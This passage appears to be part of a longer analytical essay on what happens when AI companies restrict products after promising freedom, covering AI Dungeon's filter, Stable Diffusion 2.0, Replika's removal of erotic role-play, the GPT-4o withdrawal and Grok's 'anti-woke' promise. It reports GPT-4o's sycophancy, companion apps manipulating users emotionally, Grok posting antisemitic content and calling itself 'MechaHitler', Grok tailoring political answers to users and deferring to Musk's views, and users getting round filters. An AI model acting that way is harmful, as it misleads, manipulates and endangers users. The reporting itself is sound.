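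Players began to see the message "The AI doesn't know what to say." The filter flagged a mention of an "8-year-old laptop". It also flagged a story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle just after the player used a swear word, and in another story by the same player, it blocked a mother from hugging her children goodbye. Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* reported that some stories the filter should have caught got through. Latitude also banned some players automatically, including people whose offending text the AI had written. Players traced part of the problem to the material Latitude had used to train its version of the model. Latitude removed that material and trained a new version, but later found that OpenAI's underlying model also contained unsafe data.

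The game's rating in Google's app store fell from a high of 4.8 to 2.6, and players said they were cancelling subscriptions. The restriction also created a market for a new rival that promised to be permissive. NovelAI gained more than 6,000 members on its chat server within days, before it had a product to test. It opened to subscribers that June, and its *Frequently Asked Questions* offers "an unprecedented level of freedom".

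Many players accepted a ban on sexual stories about children but complained about mistakes in enforcing it and about staff reading private fiction. Much of the anger therefore had little to do with Latitude's promise. A player who analysed 188,000 stories exposed by a security flaw found sexually explicit words in 31% of them, so many people had reason to fear a human reader. The expectation of freedom mattered more to players who predicted further censorship. One wrote that it was hard to invest in a product whose rules would be "increasingly and arbitrarily expanded".

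Latitude could fix much of this without dropping the rule. According to Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study*, in August 2021 it ended manual review and agreed with OpenAI that requests caught by OpenAI's filter would go to Latitude's own, slower models instead of stopping the game. AI Dungeon now generates several replies at once, so if the filter rejects one, the player can receive another. Latitude does not moderate unpublished single-player stories.

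### Retraining or replacing the model

A company can teach a model to decline certain requests by training it further, which changes the model itself. OpenAI, for example, first trains a model on examples of ideal answers. It then has the model write responses, scores them, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. A model trained to decline requests this way refuses in its own words, which may be gentler and better suited to the conversation than an error message.

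Releasing a new version of a model is slower than editing its prompt, because each version needs tests of its abilities, safety and manner. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year. Changes can also interact. OpenAI believes that several adjustments in the April 2025 update had each looked beneficial but together made the model too eager to please. Its tests of the update had looked good, and most users who tried it early liked it.

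Replacing a model can be quick if the company has kept an acceptable earlier version. OpenAI began restoring the previous GPT-4o on the Monday after the prompt edit, and the rollback took about 24 hours. But a rollback discards whatever the newer version did better. On a companion app such as Replika, replacing the model can also make users feel that their companion is no longer the same.

### Stable Diffusion 2.0

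A company can also remove unwanted material from the data used to train its next model. Stability AI did this with Stable Diffusion, which makes images from written descriptions. The company released the first version in August 2022 with *open weights*, meaning anyone could download the numbers that make up the trained model and run it on their own computer. That version's training data, collected from the web, contained pornography and some images of child sexual abuse.

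Stability AI filtered adult images out of the training data for version 2.0, released that November. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, argued that an open model trained on both images of children and sexual images could combine them, so the training data had to exclude one or the other. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* reports accusations of censorship. A user quoted by Artnet News said the decision went against the company's original values and asked, "What happened to being a snapshot of the internet?"

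The data filter wrongly removed so many ordinary photographs of people that version 2.0 was worse at drawing them. Within weeks, Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) announced a less aggressive filter that still excluded adult content. Users also suspected the company of removing the work of artists whose styles they could no longer imitate. Mostaque said it hadn't, and attributed the change to a new component for interpreting text. When a company releases a restriction together with other changes, customers may blame the restriction for effects of the other changes.

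Kamachee, Casper and colleagues later counted modified versions of Stable Diffusion on Civitai, a site where people share image models, in *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025). They found 37,075 models tagged as adult derived from version 1 and 186 from version 2. Part of that gap reflects version 2's lower popularity. But the ratio of adult models to others was also lower for version 2 (0.20, compared with 0.49 for version 1), which suggests that the filter made it less useful for pornography.

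The release of Stable Diffusion 2.0 did not affect the copies of version 1 that people already had. Stability AI could stop distributing the old weights but could not recall them. Two years later, models based on version 1.5 were still the most popular means of making child abuse imagery in the dark-web communities described in a Partnership on AI (2024) case study. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found that version 1.5 still had more than 3 million downloads a month on Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models. Copies also remained available after websites later removed models. When Civitai banned models that imitate real people in May 2025, users archived more than 5,000 of them and uploaded them to Hugging Face.

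Kamachee and colleagues infer that Stability AI resumed training on sexual images after the backlash, starting with the SDXL model in July 2023. SDXL's ratio of adult models to others was 0.69. If the inference is right, users' anger weakened the restriction, which is one effect a permissive promise could have. But the company didn't disclose how much sexual material SDXL's training data contained, and even without any talk of original values, users might have objected just as strongly to losing a capability.

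### Restricting features and users

The remaining tools don't require a judgment on each request. A company can switch off a feature within hours, as Latitude did with a page where players read one another's AI Dungeon stories. Users see that the feature is gone, and those who used it harmlessly lose it too. Removing a feature can still be hard to enforce when it is a kind of conversation. Luka needed scripted deflections to keep Replika's characters away from erotic role-play. In an emergency, a company can suspend the whole service. The Decoder reported that xAI did this with Grok in July 2025 while it removed prompt instructions that had led to extremist posts.

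Paywalls and country blocks restrict who may use a feature, and xAI applied both to Grok in 2026. A company that already handles payments and estimates users' locations can add either quickly. A paywall keeps out casual users, including harmless ones, but an abuser can continue by subscribing. A country block can satisfy a local regulator, but someone elsewhere can still make a sexual image of a person who lives in the blocked country.

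Age assurance takes longer to introduce, partly because the company needs a way to correct mistakes. It misses some minors and restricts some adults, but a smaller share of its restrictions are mistaken than in screening for rare harmful chats. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a service has 10 million users, a tenth of them under 18, and that its age estimate catches 90% of the minors and wrongly restricts 5% of the adults. It restricts 900,000 minors and 450,000 adults, so a third of the restricted users are adults. In the earlier example, about 91% of the affected chats were harmless.

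Those adults usually have to prove their age, perhaps with an identity document or a photo of their face. Character.AI adopted age checks when it ended open-ended chat for minors. The method suits a company that promised adults freedom, because most of them keep it. But an adult who chose a permissive service for private sexual conversations may be especially unwilling to show it a passport.

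## Replika and the loss of an intimate feature

Luka could have used several of these tools in February 2023 to respond to Italy's order about minors on Replika. It strengthened the app's age checks, but it also removed erotic role-play, even for adults who had paid for it. Researchers have since compared the episode with the protests after OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. OpenAI had made no permissive promise about GPT-4o, so the comparison helps separate the effect of such a promise from that of users' attachment.

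### What Luka sold, removed and restored

Luka offered intimacy both in its advertisements for flirting and role-play and in the app, where subscribers could choose their relationship with their Replika. De Freitas and colleagues quote the app's descriptions of two of these choices, a partner for a loving relationship and a spouse with whom the user could exchange vows and "roleplay married life". Luka's general slogan was "The AI companion who cares: Always here to listen and talk." It leads customers to expect a companion who won't turn them away, but it isn't a permissive promise because it doesn't specify what the model will allow.

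Before the removal, some users had complained that their Replikas made uninvited sexual advances. These users might have welcomed a restriction, but a setting that let each user turn sexual content off could have served them equally well without taking it away from those who wanted it.

The Italian order of 3 February gave Luka 20 days to meet the regulator's requirements, with a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual revenue if it failed. The order covered only Italians' data, so Luka could in principle have confined its response to Italy. Instead it changed the app everywhere without warning, and customers did not know why or how long the change would last.

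Luka said it had never meant the app for erotic role-play. It could have removed the feature for that reason without a regulator's order, so the statement doesn't establish what prompted the decision. De Freitas and colleagues describe the removal as a response to the order, and Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, also traces it to the regulator's concerns about minors, but both are outsiders' accounts of Luka's reasons. De Freitas and colleagues date the order and the update to the same day, which suggests a connection, although such a quick change might also mean that Luka was already preparing it.

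The statement about the app's purpose was a poor answer to subscribers, since Luka had advertised the feature and charged for it. The statement may still accurately describe why Luka built the app. Kuyda's account of romantic use emerging around 2018 suggests that customers discovered they could use the app this way before Luka began selling the feature. If so, Replika's promise was implied at first and became explicit when Luka started selling it.

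On 24 March Luka grandfathered in anyone who had signed up before 1 February by offering them the old version. Kuyda said the only way to make up for users' loss was to "give them their partners back exactly the way they were". She described the loss of a partner and did not mention a broken commitment. The cut-off date is consistent with either reason for the offer, because the people who had joined under the old advertisements were also the ones with an established companion to lose. The offer did not cover later customers, and Luka had to rely on its age checks to exclude any minors who had joined before February.

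Luka therefore acted quickly and then partly retreated. The retreat weakened the restriction, but this is a reversal cost only if the promise, and not just the loss of the feature, caused the backlash.

### What users wrote before and after

For the third of their five main studies, De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 archived Reddit posts that 3,784 people wrote in January and February 2023, in forums with "replika" in their names. Software classified each post as positive, negative or neutral, and the researchers compared the posts from before 3 February with those from that date onward.

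| | 1 January to 2 February | 3 to 28 February |
|---|---|---|
| All posts a day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts a day | 23 | 141 |
| Positive posts a day | 24 | 60 |
| Posts mentioning refunds, in total | 3 | 321 |
| Posts flagged for mental health, in total | 4 | 63 |

People posted four times as often after the update, which accounts for much of the sixfold rise in negative posts. The share of posts that were negative rose from about 25% to 38%, the share flagged for mental health from 0.13% to 0.65%, and the share mentioning refunds from 0.10% to 3.30%. Positive posts also increased, but this did not mean that many users were pleased. Among posts that a second program had labelled joyful, the researchers found jokes at the companions' expense, irony, tips for getting round the filter and fond memories of the old Replika.

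The reaction was specific to this update. The daily share of negative posts rose by an average of 11 percentage points and stayed above its earlier level for nearly a month. By comparison, the share fell by one point over the same weeks of 2022 and by four points around another Replika update in June 2023.

Two of the researchers also read samples of posts to check the software's work. Of 100 posts it had classified as sad, 65 explicitly expressed sadness, 60 connected the sadness to changes in the user's Replika, and 40 described the companion as lost altogether. Of 100 posts examined for serious problems such as depression, 34 explicitly mentioned a mental health struggle, and 32 blamed it on the changes. These posts are users' own accounts rather than diagnoses. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review of reactions to losing companion AI, concludes that the evidence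 does not establish emotional dependency on such systems as a clinical disorder.

The refund requests are the nearest thing in these data to a complaint about a broken bargain, but a customer who had never seen an advertisement for a paid feature might still want a refund when it was removed. De Freitas and colleagues also cite a study of Reddit discussions whose title repeats one user's comparison of removing erotic role-play from Replika to removing the guns or cars from Grand Theft Auto, a video game about crime. That user was complaining that Luka had taken away the point of the product. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) summarises another study of the removal, in which users expressed betrayal as well as grief and argued about whether they or the company should control the relationship.

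Only subscribers could use erotic role-play, but users of the free version also complained that their Replikas' personalities had changed. Luka had not broken a promise of erotic role-play to them, since they had never bought it.

### A different individual

De Freitas and colleagues base their idea of identity discontinuity on research into how people judge whether someone is still the same person. People give more weight to moral character and personality than to memory. Likewise, when a relative has a degenerative brain disease, a change of character makes them seem more of a stranger than forgetfulness does.

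By that standard, a Replika that keeps its name and appearance but stops returning affection has changed in the way that matters most. Losing a feature from a word processor may annoy people, but *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that Replika users called their companions "lobotomized" and said they felt sexually rejected.

Two surveys show how close these relationships can be. In the first, 101 people recruited from Replika forums rated their relationship with the companion as closer and more satisfying than one with a close friend. Only close family members scored higher. In the second, 120 Replika users imagined losing various things they valued. On a 100-point scale of mourning, they gave Replika 64, a pet 75 and a favourite brand 47. They rated their expected disappointment at losing Replika at 75, the same as for a favourite app, so Replika stood out because people expected to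 mourn it. A customer who only felt cheated would more likely be disappointed than bereaved, though the survey asked about Replika ceasing to exist, not about it being restricted.

The researchers then tested the explanation in an experiment with 320 users of various AI companions. Participants imagined that the company had updated their app. Some read that the companion thought and acted as before. Others read that it had lost interest in deep interactions, rejected their attempts to spend time together and treated them coldly. Half of each group also read that they could return to the original companion. The table gives average mourning on a scale of 0 to 100.

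| | No option to revert | Option to revert |
|---|---|---|
| Companion unchanged | 8.5 | 16.2 |
| Companion turns cold | 50.6 | 39.0 |

Coldness alone raised mourning by 42 points, and the option to revert reduced that increase by about 12 points. A statistical analysis linked the mourning to participants' belief that the companion's identity had changed. The option to revert seemed to reduce mourning by weakening that belief, though it did not remove it. In the group whose companion had stayed the same, the option made mourning slightly worse. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that it may have made people suspect a hidden change.

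Even an improvement can make users mourn a companion. In the last experiment, 302 companion users read about one of three updates. Mourning scores averaged 13.9 among those who read that their companion had not changed and 21.4 among those who read that it had become better at understanding language. The third group read that their companion could now talk to over 8,000 other people at once and was deeply in love with more than 600 of them. They averaged 40.0, although they agreed that the new version was technically more capable.

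Nobody in these experiments lost a feature that a company had advertised to them. In the experiment on coldness, most participants regarded their companion as a friend, and 77% had no subscription. People can therefore mourn a change in a companion even if nobody made them a permissive promise. The experiments can't show whether such a promise makes the mourning worse, because they never varied what the company had promised. The researchers could have tested this by showing half the participants an advertisement for a feature before telling everyone that it had been removed.

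A supplementary study found that a perceived change of identity led to more mourning among people who had invested more in the app, as measured by their subscriptions. A subscription involves a commitment by the company, but people who are already attached are also more likely to buy one, so the finding may reflect their attachment rather than the commitment.

The participants were also predicting how they would feel about an imaginary update. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes a survey of Replika users taken shortly after the actual removal. Users who thought their companion's identity had changed reported more mourning and worse mental health. But people who were already distressed may have been quicker to conclude that the companion was different.

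Relying on forums is also a problem because people who post about Replika on Reddit are likely to be among its most devoted users. The survey of closeness recruited partly from a forum called "replika_uncensored". Customers who were indifferent to the change, or relieved by it, had less reason to post.

### The protests over GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and most users lost access to the old model. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default for 451 days, according to Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) describes an immediate backlash, with people complaining that GPT-5 was "neutered", had forgotten their earlier rapport and could not follow the private language they had developed with GPT-4o. Within days, Altman restored the old model for paying customers.

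The dispute continued into 2026. In late September 2025, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT confirmed that the service could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had selected. In October, Altman announced erotica for adults, and OpenAI promised a ChatGPT personality closer to what people had liked in GPT-4o. OpenAI then retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice.

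The withdrawal in August 2025 is the better comparison with Replika, because by the following February Altman had promised erotica but not yet delivered it. Some of the people protesting then may have had that promise in mind.

Lai studied the first protest through 1,482 English-language posts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read every post. About 27% expressed an attachment to GPT-4o as a companion or friend, about 13% described depending on it for work, and about 6% did both. Most posts fitted none of the study's categories. One creative professional called the model a partner in the business and said losing it without notice was a huge blow. OpenAI therefore angered people who wanted a reliable tool as well as people who had lost a companion.

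Lai argues that the denial of choice turned these separate grievances into a collective demand for rights. One user wrote, "We paid for model choices, not a single forced funnel." Like Replika's subscribers, this user accused a company of withdrawing something that customers had bought. But the user thought they had bought a choice of models, which had nothing to do with permissiveness. People can infer a promise from almost any feature they have grown used to, so it is hard to tell from their complaints how much a company's actual words mattered.

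The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people writing under a protest hashtag may exaggerate. Lai also measured the link between lost choice and talk of rights by searching for set phrases, and treats the result as an association, not a proven cause.

Other studies found similar grief elsewhere. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) found that 27% of discussions in a Reddit community for people with AI companions concerned model updates and loss, particularly the change from GPT-4o to GPT-5. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) compared comments in Japanese and English. A Japanese user who called the old model "a friend of my heart" had cried all morning, while an English-speaking user objected that the new version reasoned badly. Wu's much larger collection, 61,846 posts in several languages from August 2025 to March 2026, covers both withdrawals of GPT-4o. In it, people wanted to keep the model because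 of what they had built up through long use, but also because they found the replacement inadequate and OpenAI's decisions unreasonable.

### Promise or attachment

De Freitas and his colleagues later compared the two events. According to Boles, they analysed 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT, covering the 30 days before and after each update.

| | Replika, February 2023 | ChatGPT, August 2025 |
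|---|---|---|
| Permissive promise | Yes | No |
| Negative posts before | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about loss that also mentioned mental health | about 20% | about 15% |

The share of negative posts rose by 25 percentage points for Replika and 13 for ChatGPT. The events differed in other ways that could explain the 12-point difference, so it should not be attributed to Luka's promise. Boles connects the stronger reaction to Replika's explicit focus on intimate relationships. Luka also gave no warning, whereas OpenAI had announced GPT-5 in advance. OpenAI restored GPT-4o to paying users within days, so they had it back for most of the 30 days after the update, while Replika's users had to wait seven weeks.

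The size of the difference is also uncertain. De Freitas and colleagues had earlier found that about 25% of posts about Replika were negative before the update, not 13%. On those figures, the negative share rose by 13 points, the same as for ChatGPT. The two analyses covered slightly different periods and may have classified posts differently, so the match could be a coincidence. Still, the comparison gives little support to the idea that a permissive promise roughly doubles the backlash.

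Comparing users of the same product is more informative, because they have been exposed to much the same marketing. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, interprets the protests through attachment theory, which psychologists developed to explain the bond between infants and their caregivers. Someone who is attached to a person seeks comfort from them when distressed, and suffers when they are gone. On both Replika and ChatGPT, users who described the chatbot as this kind of partner were more likely to show signs of poor mental health and to long for the old version. Attachment can explain the reactions of ChatGPT users, and why some Replika users reacted so much more strongly than others, neither of which Luka's promise can explain. However, De Freitas told Boles that the most affected users may also differ in other respects, such as having fewer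 friends offline.

The speed of the reversals also suggests that permissive promises were not the main reason the companies retreated. Luka, which had made such a promise, took seven weeks, while OpenAI, which had not, restored GPT-4o within days. But a regulator was threatening to fine Luka, whereas OpenAI could restore an old model without defying anyone.

Luka's advertisements may still have added to the grief indirectly by encouraging people to become attached, but attachment can also develop without such encouragement. *Alignment Is Not Enough* cites an analysis of 582 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2021 that found patterns of emotional dependence on Replika well before the removal. An app's design can also strengthen the bond. De Freitas describes an audit of five major companion platforms, all of which used emotional manipulation when users tried to leave, such as making them feel guilty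 for neglecting the companion. A company that does this makes its later safety changes more painful, regardless of how it advertises.

In terms of the earlier model, most of the grief seems to belong to *K*, the cost Luka would have faced for changing a beloved companion even if it had promised nothing. The reversal cost, *A*, is more visible in the demands for refunds, the screenshots of advertisements and the accusations of betrayal. These were a smaller part of what people wrote, but they may have mattered more to Luka than their number suggests, since a subscriber who wants money back threatens the company's income, unlike a grieving one who keeps paying.

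### Replika by 2026

Luka removed the feature worldwide, which upset customers in every country where Replika was available. According to Boles, the app was still banned in Italy in September 2026. The Italian regulator, which had objected to the app, had fined Luka €5 million the year before.

Replika survived elsewhere. De Freitas's 2026 paper reports 2.5 million users, but his earlier paper with colleagues gave the same number, so it doesn't show whether the app gained or lost customers after the removal. The industry also had no accepted way to end or alter these relationships. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) found in *“Death” of a Chatbot* that no companion platform had deliberately designed how a companion should end, and they expected new rules protecting vulnerable users to make such endings more common.

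## Grok as an "anti-woke" chatbot

Elon Musk promised Grok's customers a chatbot free of the liberal bias he saw in ChatGPT. That promise was less definite than erotic role-play, the feature Replika's subscribers could name as their loss when Luka removed it. xAI has never withdrawn the promise, but supporters have complained that Grok falls short of it and have pressed the company to change the opinions in its answers.

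### From "TruthGPT" to Grok

Musk made the promise before he had a product. In April 2023 he told the television host Tucker Carlson that he would build "TruthGPT", a "maximum truth-seeking AI", to counter ChatGPT's politics (Fortune, 2023). He also accused OpenAI's programmers of training their model to lie or stay silent on sensitive questions. In February of that year, OpenAI had written that it didn't want ChatGPT to favour any political group.

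By November the product had a new name, Grok. According to Fortune (2023), Musk called it "based", internet slang for being unashamed of unfashionable and often right-wing opinions. In a milder launch notice, xAI wrote that Grok would answer "spicy questions" and had a "rebellious streak", but also that AI tools should be useful to people "of all backgrounds and political views". A customer who had followed all this could reasonably have expected a model that refused less, one that put accuracy first, one that was politically neutral or one that agreed with conservatives.

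### A promise with no fixed content

There is no simple test for whether a chatbot is "woke", so Grok's supporters asked it about whatever subject they cared about and judged the answer by whether they agreed with it. Replika's subscribers, by contrast, could find out with one message whether their companion would still role-play.

Complaints about Grok began as soon as xAI opened it to X's paying subscribers on 8 December 2023. In *Elon Musk promised an anti-‘woke’ chatbot. It’s not going as planned*, Oremus describes the first two weeks. A user asked whether trans women are real women, and Grok answered "yes". An anti-vaccine influencer asked why vaccines cause autism, and Grok replied that they don't. Both times Grok answered a contentious question directly, as xAI had said it would in the launch notice, but the users complained because they had expected it to agree with them.

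The vaccine answer also shows why xAI could not satisfy everyone by trying harder. A truth-seeking model has to contradict the influencer, so xAI could please him only by making Grok give a false answer. Every correction in one direction breaks the promise as another customer understood it.

A vague political promise has an advantage for xAI, though, because the company could renew it while tightening its rules on images. In March 2026, two months after xAI began restricting sexualised images, a spokesperson told Fox News that Grok 4.20 was "the only non-woke AI in existence" (Miller, 2026, *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*). At the time, federal rules against "woke AI" gave companies another reason to use the label.

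### Complaint, reply and adjustment

The psychologist Jordan Peterson, who has a large conservative following, wrote in December 2023 that Grok was nearly "as woke" as ChatGPT. Musk blamed the "woke nonsense" in Grok's internet training data and promised that Grok would improve. That same month, someone posted a chart by the researcher David Rozado that placed Grok on the political left. Musk said the chart exaggerated but announced "immediate action" to move Grok "closer to politically neutral".

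Users could also hold xAI to its promise. In February 2025 they found that someone had instructed Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that an xAI engineer blamed a colleague who had come from OpenAI and said the company had reversed the change as soon as users pointed it out. The restriction was small and served only xAI's owner, and the company withdrew it because it contradicted what xAI said it stood for.

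The pattern of complaint and adjustment is clearest in the summer of 2025. In June, Grok told a user that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) notes that this was correct. After another user complained that the answer was too progressive, Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. He then asked X users for facts that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" to use in training. Some replies claimed that second-hand smoke doesn't exist and that Michelle Obama is a man.

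On 4 July Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". By 6 July the company had added an instruction to its system prompt to give politically incorrect answers. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, the New York Times later asked Grok a question about violence under different versions of the prompt. With the May prompt, Grok responded that it couldn't answer "without neutral statistics". With the July prompt, it associated the left with more violent incidents.

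eWeek's *Elon Musk’s AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025) describes another complaint, this one about what Grok had called the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk called Grok's answer an "idiotic response", and by the next day Grok was giving a different one. By Fearon's reasoning, each such reply from Musk made retreat harder. The replies also showed supporters that a complaint could get results.

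Most of these changes altered what Grok said without making it refuse more, and some encouraged it to say things it had previously avoided.

### The outburst of July 2025

In the prompt published that weekend, xAI told Grok to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were "well substantiated". Grok replies publicly on X when users tag it, so anyone could see how it responded under these instructions.

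On Tuesday 8 July, a troll account using the name Cindy Steinberg celebrated the deaths of children in floods in Texas. Grok pointed to the surname and added "every damn time", a phrase from an antisemitic meme. When a user asked which twentieth-century figure could best deal with the problem, Grok named Adolf Hitler. It then recommended rounding people up and sending them to camps, and called itself "MechaHitler", after a video game character. Neo-Nazi accounts provoked further posts, and other users got Grok to write violent rape stories.

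By that afternoon Grok had stopped posting text. xAI removed the line about politically incorrect claims the same day, deleted many of the posts and said it had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". Turkey blocked some access to Grok, and Poland planned to report xAI to the European Commission. The Anti-Defamation League, which had defended Musk earlier in the year, called the update "irresponsible, dangerous and antisemitic". On Wednesday Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and launched its successor, Grok 4.

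xAI apologised late on Friday for "horrific behavior". It blamed an update containing *deprecated code*, meaning old code that should no longer have been in use, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The company said that this code had run for 16 hours and was separate from the language model itself. Staff had experimented with the instructions to find which ones caused the behaviour, and xAI named three in a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025). One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. The third told it to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. Together, xAI said, they led Grok to reinforce whatever hatred was already in a thread.

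Grok 4 soon had related problems. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web, found the jokes about MechaHitler and repeated them. When they asked for its opinion on a contested subject, it sometimes looked up Musk's. AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025) confirmed that it did so when asked whether humans should colonise Mars. According to xAI, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, so it searched for what its maker thought. The company had never defined an "anti-woke" answer, and Grok used its owner's views in place of a definition. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI said this behaviour was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and told Grok to rely on independent analysis.

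Reports disagree about whether xAI restored or removed the line in Grok's prompt that permitted politically incorrect claims. The Decoder says that on 15 July xAI brought back a prompt permitting them. BusinessGhana's *xAI says it has fixed Grok 4's problematic responses* says the company removed that permission from Grok 4's prompt but kept the instruction to assume the media are biased. Both may be right, since xAI had separate prompts for its chat assistant and for the bot that replies on X.

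### How far Grok's answers moved

The earliest tests found that Grok resembled the models it was meant to oppose. Rozado gave 24 models eleven political questionnaires around the turn of 2024, and most chatbots, including Grok, came out left of centre. The Decoder notes that he didn't find this lean in models without the extra training that turns them into assistants. That weakens Musk's explanation that the internet was to blame, because companies control the extra training.

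To measure how Grok changed in 2025, The New York Times gave it the same 41 questions under system prompts xAI had used at different dates. The questions came from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. By 11 July, answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion, had moved left, according to FlowingData (2025). A version that xAI sold to businesses without these prompts gave much more neutral answers, close to those of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. The comparison is good evidence that the prompts caused the shift to the right, and the answers that moved left show that xAI had little control over the result.

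A single score can hide that a chatbot answers some people and evades others. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) reports on 7,500 conversations with six systems. Scripted users revealed their politics in small talk, then asked a question and pressed twice for a direct answer. Any reply that took no position counted as a refusal. The table shows the results on abortion, where 0 means it should always be illegal and 10 means always legal.

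| System | Replies that took a position | Average position, from the lowest-scoring group of users to the highest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT (OpenAI) | 93% | 4.82 to 8.40 |
| DeepSeek | 24% | 0.09 to 8.21 |
| Mistral | 22% | 6.65 to 8.35 |
| Grok 4.3 | 15% | 0.07 to 4.05 |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 8% | Moderate |
| Gemma (Google) | 0% | None |

xAI had advertised that Grok would answer questions other AI systems reject, yet on this subject OpenAI's model took a position about six times as often as Grok. When Grok took a position, it was usually conservative.

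Timoneda had saved the same conversations from February 2026 with an older version, Grok 3. It agreed with both sides, scoring 9.2 with strongly liberal users and 1.9 with moderately conservative ones. Grok 4.3 gave liberals answers between 3.9 and 4.7 but still agreed with conservatives. Counting refusals as neutral makes this change almost disappear, with averages of 5.10 and 4.72. Timoneda warns that the data can't show whether xAI intended the change.

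Some other tests had similar results. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) compared six models on 107 propositions from the Swedish election. Grok's positions had the lowest average correlation with those of the other models, 0.627, compared with 0.822 for Claude. On repealing Sweden's gender recognition law, Grok scored 1.92, close to the maximum support of 2, while the others averaged 0.79. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) cites an evaluation in which Grok was the only right-leaning model of eight, but it also cites work that placed Grok in the left-leaning majority.

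Convovo, a design studio led by a Cornell professor, asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in nearly 500 races in the 2026 US midterm elections, and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Grok recommended the Republican 92% of the time and GPT the Democrat 97% of the time, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic districts.

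OpenAI objected that the researchers had used a developer interface rather than ChatGPT itself. Much of Grok's preference may come from its search results, which included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers and posts on X in 41%. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Grok declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases without web access.

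Some results don't fit the picture of a right-wing chatbot. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) found that Grok 4.3 leaned towards urgent action on climate change and towards Ukraine in its war with Russia, much as a small OpenAI model did. It also found that the measured lean depends on how researchers construct their prompts. Grok's answers were on average 0.36 points from neutral when neutral prompts were built from templates, but only 0.05 points when a language model wrote them. Differences between studies therefore aren't enough to show that xAI changed anything. The New York Times and Timoneda provide better evidence of change because each asked different versions of Grok the same questions.

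xAI has also applied its politics beyond the chatbot. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) compared biographies of 1,022 American politicians in Grokipedia, its AI-written encyclopedia, with those in Wikipedia. On average, Grokipedia moved Republicans' biographies to the right and left Democrats' where they were.

### The case for a competitor

Musk was right that rival chatbots leaned left. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) summarises studies that found this lean in questionnaires and in AI-generated text, which was closer to the language of Democratic legislators in the US than to that of Republicans. Ordinary users noticed it too. Timoneda found that OpenAI's model took a liberal position on abortion when given no information about the user, and that it agreed emphatically with liberals but offered conservatives a compromise. If several popular products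 share a lean, a conservative customer has a legitimate reason to want an alternative.

OpenAI disputes how much this matters, and told Fox News that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in real use showed detectable political bias. That figure and the Convovo result can both be true, because few people tell a chatbot to choose a candidate without hedging.

The political lean of rival chatbots is a better argument for a neutral model than for one that leans the other way. Users in one of the studies preferred neutral answers, and xAI already sold a version of Grok that gave them. The right-leaning version was also less accurate with users sceptical of climate change. On Timoneda's scale, where 10 is the scientific consensus on climate change, Grok scored 9.64 when it had no information about the user's views and 6.78 with a strong sceptic. For four of the other five systems, scores differed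 by less than 0.2 points between sceptics and believers.

### How much the promise explains

xAI's account of July 2025 as an engineering error has a good deal in its favour. Two of the three instructions it blamed concern tone and engagement, and a bot that copies the tone of a thread full of neo-Nazis could produce neo-Nazi posts whatever its maker thinks of "woke" AI. Microsoft made no anti-woke promise about Tay, the chatbot it released on Twitter in 2016, yet users had Tay praising Hitler in less than 24 hours. The timing fits as well. The published line about politically incorrect claims had been in place since the weekend, whereas xAI said the faulty code ran for only 16 hours. If The Decoder is right that the permission returned on 15 July, it did so apparently without a second outburst, although by then xAI had also said it was blocking hate speech before Grok posted.

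Outsiders can't fully check this account. Willison found that the instruction about offending the politically correct had never appeared in the prompts xAI published. An engineering mistake may have revived that instruction, but someone probably wrote it to deliver what Musk had promised. Another developer, Ian Bicking, objected that changing a prompt doesn't make other companies' models produce Nazi rhetoric. If a few lines were enough to do so with Grok, its safety training was weaker than theirs. A company that disparages its rivals' caution may invest less in such training, but so may a young company in a hurry, and xAI released Grok 4 the day after the incident.

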